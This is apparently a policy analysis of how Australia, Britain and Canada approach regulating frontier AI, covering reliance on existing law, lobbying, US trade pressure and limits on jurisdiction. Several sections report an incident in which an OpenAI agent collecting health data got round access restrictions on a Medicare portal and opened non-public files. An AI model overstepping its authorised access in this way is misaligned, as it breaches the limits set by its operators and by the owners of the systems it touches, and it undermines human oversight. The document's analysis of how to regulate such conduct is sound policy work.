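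Under an "existing law first" approach, people who want a new rule must show that current law is inadequate, so inconclusive evidence favours leaving the law alone. Medicines licensing instead puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

How much proof to demand is a separate choice. Under a strict version of the position, only harm that has already happened counts. A looser version would also count a worrying test result, or a careful reading of the statutes showing that nobody has authority over a plausible danger. The two versions lead to very different policies, and ministers rarely say which they hold.

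There are good reasons to make people who want new rules show first that existing law falls short. An existing law comes with court decisions, trained staff and lawyers who know what it means, and it may cover more than people assume. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the national AI plan, reports that a Treasury review of consumer law found people have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* points out that companies also have less compliance work if the law stays as it is.

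### Australia's guardrails and their withdrawal

In January 2024 the Australian government concluded that its existing laws probably did not do enough about the known risks of AI, especially in high-risk uses. That September Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) describes most of them. Organisations would have had to test systems before selling them and monitor them afterwards, make sure people could understand and override them, and let people challenge decisions that harmed them.

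The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses and to general-purpose models, whose developers cannot foresee everything that customers will do with them. The government was still consulting on what "high-risk" meant, but The Conversation's *How Australia’s new AI ‘guardrails’ can clean up the messy market* gives recruitment software, some facial recognition and self-driving cars as likely examples. It also reports that the proposal was based on the premise that AI has special features that limit how well existing laws can prevent harm. So in 2024 ministers thought the case for new rules had already been made, but they had not decided whether to amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law or write a single AI Act.

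Husic lost his post after the election of May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, published an interim report, *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*. The Commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, but worried that poorly designed rules would reduce the gain. It said AI-specific rules should be a last resort, used only where existing law could not be adapted and no technology-neutral rule would work. It also said the government should pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing law for gaps.

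In March, a parliamentary committee had wanted faster action, with a working group set up within a year to consider what mandatory rules the government's own AI systems needed. Its chair, Linda Burney, feared that without proper rules "this technology will outpace the Government's ability" to make them (Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, 2025).

One of the gap reviews, TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), gave some support to each side. It found that the health department's own legislation would probably need only minor and technical changes. But it also suggested that economy-wide safeguards "such as the proposed mandatory AI guardrails", which the government was about to drop, might help where gaps did exist.

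The government published its plan on 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision on guardrails "a major reversal". MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, also read it as a final decision against mandatory guardrails or a separate AI Act. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described the work as paused, as business had wanted. The plan's safety chapter never mentions the guardrails, so it doesn't settle whether they were abandoned or paused.

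The government did not follow the Productivity Commission's advice very closely. The Commission had recommended a pause until the gap reviews were finished, but ministers decided to keep existing law as the foundation before the reviews had identified all its gaps. The plan described several reviews as still under way, including those on healthcare and copyright.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) does provide a way to find out whether existing law falls short. Regulators report any gaps to a new AI Safety Institute with a budget of A$30 million, and the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. This should work reasonably well for problems that regulators find in their own fields. It is less suited to dangers outside every regulator's field, although the institute is also meant to study the risks that arise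 when developers build and train models. The plan is, in its own words, "a starting point", which left ministers room to change course.

### From data centres to the Medicare breach

The Australian government began to change course in July 2026, before it knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate national standards for AI, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called a significant change of policy. But the standards were mostly about matters other than advanced AI. According to his *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and companies would not be able to train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

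The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a separate list that followed, promised a "digital duty of care". This would shift some of the burden of preventing foreseeable harm to users from the public to AI companies, at least for consumer products. The list included no duty to contain a model during training or to report an incident.

In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got round the access restrictions on a statistics portal on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The files held general statistics, and OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records. Reports differ on whether the agent got into three government websites or at least four. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent as a prototype that OpenAI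 was still training.

OpenAI says it discovered the breach in August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said he was considering changes to the law.

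The government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence. It was also supposed to find out whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources already thought this unlikely. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told TimesLIVE that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". Australia's main offence of unauthorised access, like Britain's, depends on a person's intention, so it is hard to apply to an agent that nobody told to break in.

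The federal police never tested whether the agent had broken existing law. They told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article's claim that the agent broke no current law is therefore a little too strong. Still, the government suspected its own website had been hacked and did not report a crime, so it presumably had little faith in the existing offence.

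### What the breach changed

A joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon in early October. Toby Walsh wrote in the Guardian that it was disappointing the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied some (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

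The committee had already sent its first recommendations to Albanese on 12 October, and the government later said its own plans were in line with them. One senator's worry about government interference in the inquiry weakens this as evidence of agreement between the parties. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports the accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter.

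On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier developers operating in Australia would face mandatory safety and security rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers would have to keep their models secure during development and after release, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks. They would also have to let independent evaluators examine their models and quickly notify the government of any incident. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

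Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would avoid the problem of intention, because prosecutors would examine the company's precautions rather than an agent's state of mind. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The full review has not been published, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check the basis for its conclusions.

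The committee's final report, released in late November, made 46 recommendations. It recommended that evaluators work inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommended that regulators be barred from using information a company was legally required to report to punish that company, though they could still investigate independently. Without this protection, the fear of fines could discourage companies from looking hard for incidents.

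In December 2025 the government was relying on existing law, and in July 2026 it still had not proposed any duty aimed specifically at frontier developers. By November it wanted a frontier regulator. Other incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, probably contributed to this change, and TimesLIVE notes that ministers were already talking more about regulation before the breach became public. But the November package's rules on reporting and on security during development match the events of June closely enough to suggest that the breach was the main reason for the package.

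The law had not changed by early December. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, has said the government intends to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Piper Alderman points out that the November announcement included no draft bill or start date and did not specify which companies or models the rules would cover. Australia made similar promises in 2024, so it is too early to call this a success.

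Supporters of trying existing law first can fairly claim that Australia shows the approach working. The government said it would act if it found a gap, and it announced new rules within two months of finding one. The 2024 guardrails might not have helped much. They required testing before a product went on sale and monitoring afterwards, but the agent that got into the portal was a prototype. A rule on human control might have covered it, but only if the law applied to models still in training.

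On the other hand, Australia was lucky with the first breach that showed its existing law fell short. Albanese himself described the direct effects as minor, and the government learned of the breach only because OpenAI chose to report it three months later.

### The gap analysis that MPs requested in Britain

British ministers have relied on existing law for longer and done less to find out where it fails. In August 2023 the Commons science committee asked for a gap analysis of the country's regulators, covering their resources and whether any needed new powers to apply the White Paper's principles. The Conservative government said in February 2024 that it would work with regulators to review possible gaps in their powers, and asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. They did, but each plan covered its regulator's own field, and an election that July brought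 in a new government.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee's successor, returned to the subject in February 2026, when Kanishka Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. She reminded him that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had promised legislation to close any gaps, and asked whether anyone had finished the analysis. Narayan talked about the gap the government had found in the Online Safety Act. When she asked whether every regulator had done its own review, he could not say and offered to write to her. He accepted that he could speak confidently about his own department's area but not about other sectors.

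His method was to ask where people were being harmed and then check whether the law covered those harms. This finds gaps that have already led to harm, but it would be hard to find a gap in the rules on frontier models this way, because the people who might be harmed don't know it yet.

The missing analysis weakens Britain's "existing law first" policy more than Australia's. If critics have to prove that existing law has gaps, somebody has to look for them, and the government is much better placed to do that than a campaign group. It can ask every regulator for a list of its powers and see confidential test results from the AI Security Institute. If the government keeps the burden of proof on its critics but never does the analysis, its policy becomes very difficult to disprove.

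### Whether copyright law already bans frontier models

At Labour's conference, Narayan made a much bolder appeal to existing law, claiming that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. If he was right, copyright law had already unintentionally banned superintelligence, and Parliament would not need to pass a ban.

John Buyers, the CMS lawyer who thought the minister was overstating the law, told Breese that training without permission would probably not be a crime, although the copyright owners could sue.

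British courts have hardly tested even that. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing told Breese that the closest case was the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, though Getty got permission to appeal. Under that ruling, a developer can train a model in a country with looser rules and offer it to British customers.

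Seven months earlier, Narayan had told the human rights committee that many of the teams behind Gemini, Google's frontier model, work in King's Cross in London. This is a good reason to doubt his claim, because companies can evidently do a large part of frontier development in Britain as long as the computers that copy the training data are elsewhere.

Even a correct version of Narayan's claim would not be an argument about safety. Copyright law treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and a developer that paid every author in full could lawfully build something that nobody could control. The government could also remove the copyright obstacle at any time, as it had proposed to do in 2024. The claim shows how an "existing law first" policy can go wrong when nobody has to do a proper review, because a minister can usually find some law that affects the activity, even though it may have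 very little to do with the danger.

### When the first proof could be a catastrophe

Suppose a frontier model helped a few people with little training to make a virus that started a pandemic, which has not happened. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 already makes it a crime in Britain to develop or produce such a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But the Act is aimed at the people who make the weapon, and does not require a developer to check whether its model would help them. Reading the Act is enough to show this gap under the looser version of "existing law first", whereas the strict version would require waiting for an outbreak.

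Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, made the main argument against waiting when he said that a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving industry means noticing growing risks too late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). Delay is tolerable when harms are small and can be put right, because the government can learn from each case before the next. The Medicare breach was such a case, and the government could learn from it about agents that escape control. There may be no such case to learn from with engineered pandemics, because a failed attempt could easily remain secret and a successful one could kill millions of people.

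The opposing argument is that a law against a disaster nobody has seen has certain costs and uncertain benefits. A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. A new rule is worth having if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance of the disaster in a year, r is the share of that chance the rule would remove, L is the damage the disaster would do and c is what the rule costs each year. Take some invented figures. If the chance is one in a thousand, the damage is £1 trillion and the rule removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth up to £100 million a year. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth only £100,000.

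Most arguments for acting early are about L, which is enormous, while the best arguments for waiting are about r. If legislators misunderstand the danger, r could be close to zero, and the rule would be worth almost nothing however terrible the disaster. This is a serious possibility, since Canada's government wrote its AI act before ChatGPT existed and left out general-purpose models, and Australia's guardrails were only loosely related to what went wrong in June.

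In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent because regulation also creates risks, which the principle would forbid too. For example, strict limits on biology models might delay a vaccine, harming patients whom nobody could identify.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, the economy depends on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for proof avoids the mistake of regulating too early, but makes it more likely that parliament will act too late to prevent harm. Which mistake is worse depends on whether it can be reversed. Nobody can reverse a pandemic, whereas parliament can repeal a bad law, although by then companies may have left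 and officials may resist giving up their powers.

This doesn't justify every precautionary rule. A ban on training powerful models would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so it is reasonable to want strong evidence first. A duty to report serious incidents or to let independent experts test a model costs far less, and it would produce the evidence that people who want to try existing law first say they need. Developers now hold most of that evidence, so critics have to prove their case without it.

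OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they support mandatory reporting of incidents caused by AI agents, according to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. They may be less willing to accept criminal liability or inspectors with access similar to an employee's.

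## Industry influence, American pressure and fear of losing investment

People who blame big technology companies for the lack of an AI law can mean different things. Companies may have lobbied against a law, the American government may have threatened to retaliate against it, or ministers may have concluded on their own that it would drive investment away. Each could cause the same delay but would leave different evidence.

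In June 2023, TIME reported on documents it had obtained showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. The draft that the European Parliament then approved left out earlier wording that would have treated it that way. This is close to the best evidence there could be that lobbying changed a draft law, but it is not proof, because the legislators might have removed the wording anyway.

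The best evidence of foreign pressure would be an explicit threat over a particular law, followed by a concession. Canada provided a clear example in June 2025, although it concerned a tax rather than AI. Donald Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's new digital services tax, and Mark Carney's government dropped it two days later, just before the first payments were due.

Ministers' own expectations are harder to detect, because only internal forecasts or candid remarks by ministers would show them directly. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments depend on businesses for jobs and growth, so they give companies much of what they want without being asked.

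Industry influence, American pressure and fear of losing investment can also combine. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* mentions that Meta planned to take its complaints about European regulation directly to Trump. A company's lobbying in Washington can therefore lead to an American threat.

### What lobbying records show

British records show who met ministers but rarely what they asked for. The statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, so OpenAI's own staff don't have to register. Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but these appear months later and describe each meeting in a few words. The lists leave out most contact with junior officials.

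In May 2025 the Guardian analysed the lists of meetings, and critics accused Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, of being too close to the industry. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites this among several complaints that Keir Starmer's government prioritised large technology companies. But a technology secretary would meet these companies whatever he thought of regulation, and Kyle was planning an AI bill at the time.

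Canada requires more disclosure. Companies must register employees who do a significant amount of lobbying and file monthly reports of arranged conversations with ministers and senior officials. The reports give the subject but not what anyone said. Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto researcher, found that most of the roughly 300 meetings the innovation ministry held about its AI act were with businesses, and very few were with groups representing citizens. That is good evidence of unequal access, but the ministry's amendments also added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which a government controlled by those developers would probably not have done.

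Australia's federal lobbying register, like Britain's, covers only consultants, and federal ministers don't routinely publish their diaries, so it is easier to judge influence by comparing what the industry publicly sought with what the government decided. When the government dropped its mandatory guardrails in December 2025, it did what business groups wanted. But weeks earlier it had rejected a copyright exception for AI training that the industry group, the Tech Council of Australia, had openly campaigned for. British developers have not obtained the exception they wanted either. Companies with strong influence over safety rules would presumably have used it on copyright too, since they had a lot of money at stake.

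Research on AI lobbying mostly concerns the United States. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might gain too much influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering policymakers toward some issues and away from others), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews help identify methods of influence, but they can't show how often those methods change a law.

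### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry makes regulation serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. An expensive licence, for example, protects the companies that already have one.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Policy must repeatedly favour the industry over the public, and the industry must have deliberately caused this. A minister who happens to agree with OpenAI isn't captured by that standard. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", where an industry weakens the rules instead of using them against competitors.

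Critics of AI companies worry about both kinds of capture, which would have opposite results. Corrosive capture would explain the lack of a law, while Stigler's kind would produce a law that large developers like. A critic who doesn't specify which kind they mean can therefore use "capture" to explain either outcome.

The worry about smaller rivals is that fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their revenue. Suppose every AI developer needed a compliance team costing £10 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of £10 million. Exempting small companies removes most of this problem, but it does less for a competitor that has just grown large enough for the law to cover it.

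Critics close to the White House made this accusation in September 2026, when OpenAI called for binding American rules, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI had partly answered it by saying the rules should cover only a handful of companies and should not restrict open models. But it also wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, not on the size of its developer. If a small company built a very capable model, a law could not satisfy both requests, and legislators would have to decide whether to cover that company.

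Former politicians' jobs are another reason people suspect capture. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them until two years after he left office. Lord Booth-Smith, who told MPs that Anthropic would withdraw a dangerous model, used to be Sunak's chief of staff. Their knowledge of government is valuable to the companies. But their jobs are weak evidence that capture explains Sunak's decision not to legislate in 2023, when he was also setting up a public body to look for dangers in those companies' models.

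### American pressure on British digital rules

The claim that Britain delayed its AI bill to please Trump depends heavily on unnamed sources. In February 2025 three people in the Labour Party told the Guardian that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* added that ministers did not want to discourage investment, particularly by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* blamed repeated delays on fear of a backlash from Washington. These reports don't independently confirm the claim, because City AM also cited three Labour sources, probably the same people, and TechRepublic traced the story to the Guardian.

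The claim is still plausible. Earlier that month the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised "excessive regulation" in Europe in a speech at the Paris AI summit. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, and said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

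Britain and the United States agreed a trade deal in May 2025 and a Tech Prosperity Deal in September. According to Kirkwood, the second was an informal memorandum covering joint AI research, American exports of models and data centres, and closer alignment of AI policy and standards. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. The deal stalled within months over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. The Financial Times reported that talks had restarted by February 2026, but the dispute over taxes and online safety continued.

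Trump's explicit threats concerned those other digital rules. In August 2025 he promised "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies (Quinn, *They're trying to make a quick buck*). In April 2026 he threatened Britain by name over its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. By June he was threatening a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*).

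The British government softened its position on the digital services tax, which raised £808 million in the 2024–25 financial year. In April, Downing Street said its position was unchanged and called the tax "hugely important" (Common Dreams' *Despite 'Big Tariff' Threat From Trump, UK Urged to 'Raise, Not Abolish'*). In August, after the Trump administration said its tariff threat was "not a bluff", Andy Burnham's new government signalled that it might reconsider (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a Politico report that ministers wanted to keep the tax until a global arrangement could replace it.

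None of these threats named Britain's AI bill, but ministers could reasonably have feared one that did. Most leading developers are American, and a memorandum Trump issued in February 2025 threatened tariffs over regulations that "discriminate" against American firms. A duty to let officials test models would apply to British and Chinese developers too, but that might not satisfy the White House. Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press.

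Britain's experience with the tax suggests that American pressure can delay or soften a policy without forcing a government to abandon it. The cyber bill suggests the same. In October, with the tariff threat still in place, ministers added a clause that Smith reads as applying to AI companies anywhere in the world.

Canada's AI act died two weeks before Trump's inauguration, so his administration cannot have killed it, though it may have discouraged Carney from introducing a replacement. Carney's retreat on the digital tax shows how vulnerable Canada is to American trade policy. Australia looks less intimidated. In the month it abandoned its AI guardrails, it began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which mainly affects American companies.

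### When competition between countries prevents regulation

Suppose Britain and Canada compete for AI investment and each must decide whether to regulate frontier developers. A country that regulates gains safety worth 3. If only one regulates, it loses investment worth 5 to the other. Otherwise, no investment moves. These numbers are invented. Each cell of the table gives Britain's result first.

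| | Canada regulates | Canada does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain regulates** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Britain does not regulate** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Canada regulates, Britain gets a payoff of 5 without a law and 3 with one. If Canada does not regulate, Britain gets 0 without a law and −2 with one. Britain is therefore better off without a law whatever Canada does, and Canada is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither country regulates, although each would prefer that both did.

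The result depends on whether the investment at risk is worth more than the safety gained. If only 1 unit of investment would move, regulating would give Britain 3 instead of 1 when Canada also regulates, and 2 instead of 0 when Canada does not. Both countries would then regulate without an agreement. Ministers don't know how much investment would move, and the companies that could tell them have a reason to exaggerate.

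The game also simplifies the benefits of safety. If a British law prevented a pandemic, Canadians would benefit even if Canada had passed no law, so each country has a reason to leave regulation to the other. If a dangerous experiment just moved from London to Toronto, Britain would gain much less than 3.

Access to a large market can make regulation the better choice for a country even if no other country regulates. A developer could avoid a law that covered only models built in Britain by building its models elsewhere and still selling them to British customers. Moving would not avoid a law that covered every model sold in Britain, so much less investment would be at risk. A developer that earned £1 billion a year in profit from British customers would lose money if it gave up those customers to avoid £50 million in compliance costs.

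Anu Bradford uses similar reasoning in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) to explain the EU's influence over companies elsewhere. Companies can often move factories and money to escape a rule, but they can't easily move their consumers. They also sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe.

Smaller markets have less of this power. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news for its Canadian users. News was worth little to Meta, so its threat to withdraw was credible. By contrast, an AI developer that withdrew its main product from Britain would lose paying customers and might struggle to win them back from a rival. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days.

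The game also shows why Burnham could reasonably want common international principles before passing a British law, as Business Quarter reports he does. If the investment at risk is large, an agreement could give both countries the result they prefer. But the agreement would need a way to detect and punish cheating, because in the table each country still gains by breaking its promise. Britain's most important competitor is the United States, whose president rejects international guardrails. If Britain waits for every competitor to agree, its law will be delayed until the least willing government does.

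### Whether AI rules have moved investment

Ministers have worried about investment. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the government had been "very keen" to secure enough capital investment to put Britain "at least on the table", according to the committee's transcript. He was talking about access to chips, not explaining the lack of an AI bill. He also told the committee that people too often assume a trade-off between innovation and safety.

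The government's treatment of its competition regulator is more revealing, because it suggests that ministers focused on growth might well hesitate to create a new regulator for AI. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority stepped down after ministers intervened because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. His interim replacement used to run Amazon's British business.

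Stargate UK is the best-known British example of investment that regulation might have discouraged. OpenAI announced the data centre project in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale, planning to start with 8,000 AI chips and possibly expand to 31,000. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project and said it would proceed when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, blamed energy costs and "regulatory uncertainty" (The National, *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, 2026).

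But the regulation in question was copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Britain had no frontier safety law for OpenAI to object to. Bloomberg also reported that the company was cutting its spending plans before going public, so it might have paused the project even if British copyright law had suited it. If uncertainty was part of the problem, a clear law might have helped more than another year of delay.

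Europe provides better evidence that regulation can delay products. In 2024 Apple postponed several AI features in the EU and blamed competition law. Meta withheld its newest multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Most of the AI Act did not yet apply, so these delays show that companies respond to digital rules, but not what a law limited to frontier safety would do. Figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI also show some delays in Britain, which has no AI law.

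Research on data protection partly supports ministers' fears of losing investment. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones after the EU's data protection law took effect. That law applies to almost every company that handles personal data, including very small ones. A duty on a few frontier developers would probably cost start-ups much less, though investors might worry that Parliament would extend it later.

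The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks ministers have misjudged the economics. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's output each year, and it argues that businesses won't adopt AI if they don't trust it. Most of that gain would come from using AI, so Britain could have much of it without hosting any frontier laboratories. But the MPs have not shown that a frontier law would increase adoption, since a small business is more likely to worry about wrong answers or leaked customer data than about an AI agent escaping from a test.

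### The developers' change of position in 2026

OpenAI publicly changed its position on 9 September 2026. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy work, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cyber security and compulsory incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the request included evaluation "gates" before deployment. These resemble the pre-release checks that British MPs want.

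NDTV reports that OpenAI also supported four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Backing a particular bill is a better sign of sincerity than calling for regulation in general, because the company would have to comply if the bill passed.

A few days later, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's European policy chief, also asked Britain to legislate. He said OpenAI supported stricter rules for the few companies building the most powerful systems, including itself, but not for start-ups with weaker ones. He told Politico that the government should use the emerging political opportunity, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. His proposal was very close to the narrow bill Labour had promised in 2024.

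By then Google DeepMind had also backed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development. In November he proposed principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*).

The companies have selfish reasons to want a law. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer predictable rules to another summer of break-ins. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it said that a careful company loses ground to a careless one. Developers face much the same dilemma as the two countries in the table, and a binding rule would also let each slow down without falling behind the others. Self-interest doesn't make the proposals bad, but it gives legislators a reason to get independent advice on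 the thresholds and test standards.

Opposition from OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a British law since September 2026. Both were publicly asking governments for binding rules, although they are among the companies that a frontier law would affect most. Burnham still told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come first, two days after speaking to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. Other businesses may object in private, especially developers of open-weight models and companies that fear a wider law. OpenAI and Anthropic might also fight a specific clause, such as one that let a regulator stop a training run.

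Industry opposition may explain more about the earlier period. Fear of losing investment and the wish to align with Washington probably contributed to the delay in early 2025, though the evidence for both comes mostly from anonymous sources. There is less public evidence that companies directly blocked the narrow bill, since it would mainly have required them to keep promises they had already made.

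In November, Australia's government promised a binding law on frontier developers, even though it faced the same companies and the same American president as Britain and was also trying to attract data centres. British ministers could have used OpenAI's support to revive their own bill, but they chose to wait for the G20.

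## Legal limits on what one parliament can enforce

Most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so a British, Canadian or Australian law on frontier AI would mainly concern work done in other countries. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these firms as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which is a little too pessimistic. A British court has several ways to enforce the law against a developer with offices in London and paying customers across Britain, though it would find it much harder to control what happens inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

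### Making a law and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules for people from its power to make people obey them. The power to make rules is very wide. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote that the UK Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. British courts would have to apply the law, but French police would not enforce it, so a Parisian who stayed out of Britain could keep smoking without being punished.

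Some British laws already apply to conduct abroad. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, wherever the bribery takes place. Parliament could create a similar offence for developers that fail to contain their models. The federal parliaments of Canada and Australia can also legislate for conduct abroad.

To enforce such a law, a government needs a person it can arrest, an asset it can seize or a market it can close. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google did business in Canada, which gave the court some power over it. Within months, a federal judge in California ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. In 2024 Australia's Federal Court refused to extend an order that X hide a video of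 a Sydney stabbing from users everywhere. The judge thought other countries would probably ignore it.

### An American model sold online in Britain

Suppose a developer trains and tests a model in California, keeps it on American servers and sells subscriptions to British customers through a website. Parliament wants AISI to examine the model before release and the model to be contained during the developer's own tests.

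Parliament's best option is probably to set conditions on sale. An Act could forbid anyone to offer a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it and the developer had shown how it ran its internal tests. Britain's medicines regulator already inspects foreign factories that supply British patients, and the factories admit the inspectors because they want to sell in Britain. But a developer that never plans to release a particular model would lose no sales by testing it carelessly. Parliament could respond by making the sale of all a developer's products depend on how it contains every model it builds, though this might cut off many British customers because of a test they knew nothing about.

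In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, to stop using Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in the country could still download its models.

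Without a new Act, a government department can refuse to buy from a developer that won't report incidents or share its test records, wherever the testing happens. If a developer agrees to these terms and then breaks them, the department can only end the contract or sue. A developer that doesn't want government business can ignore the terms.

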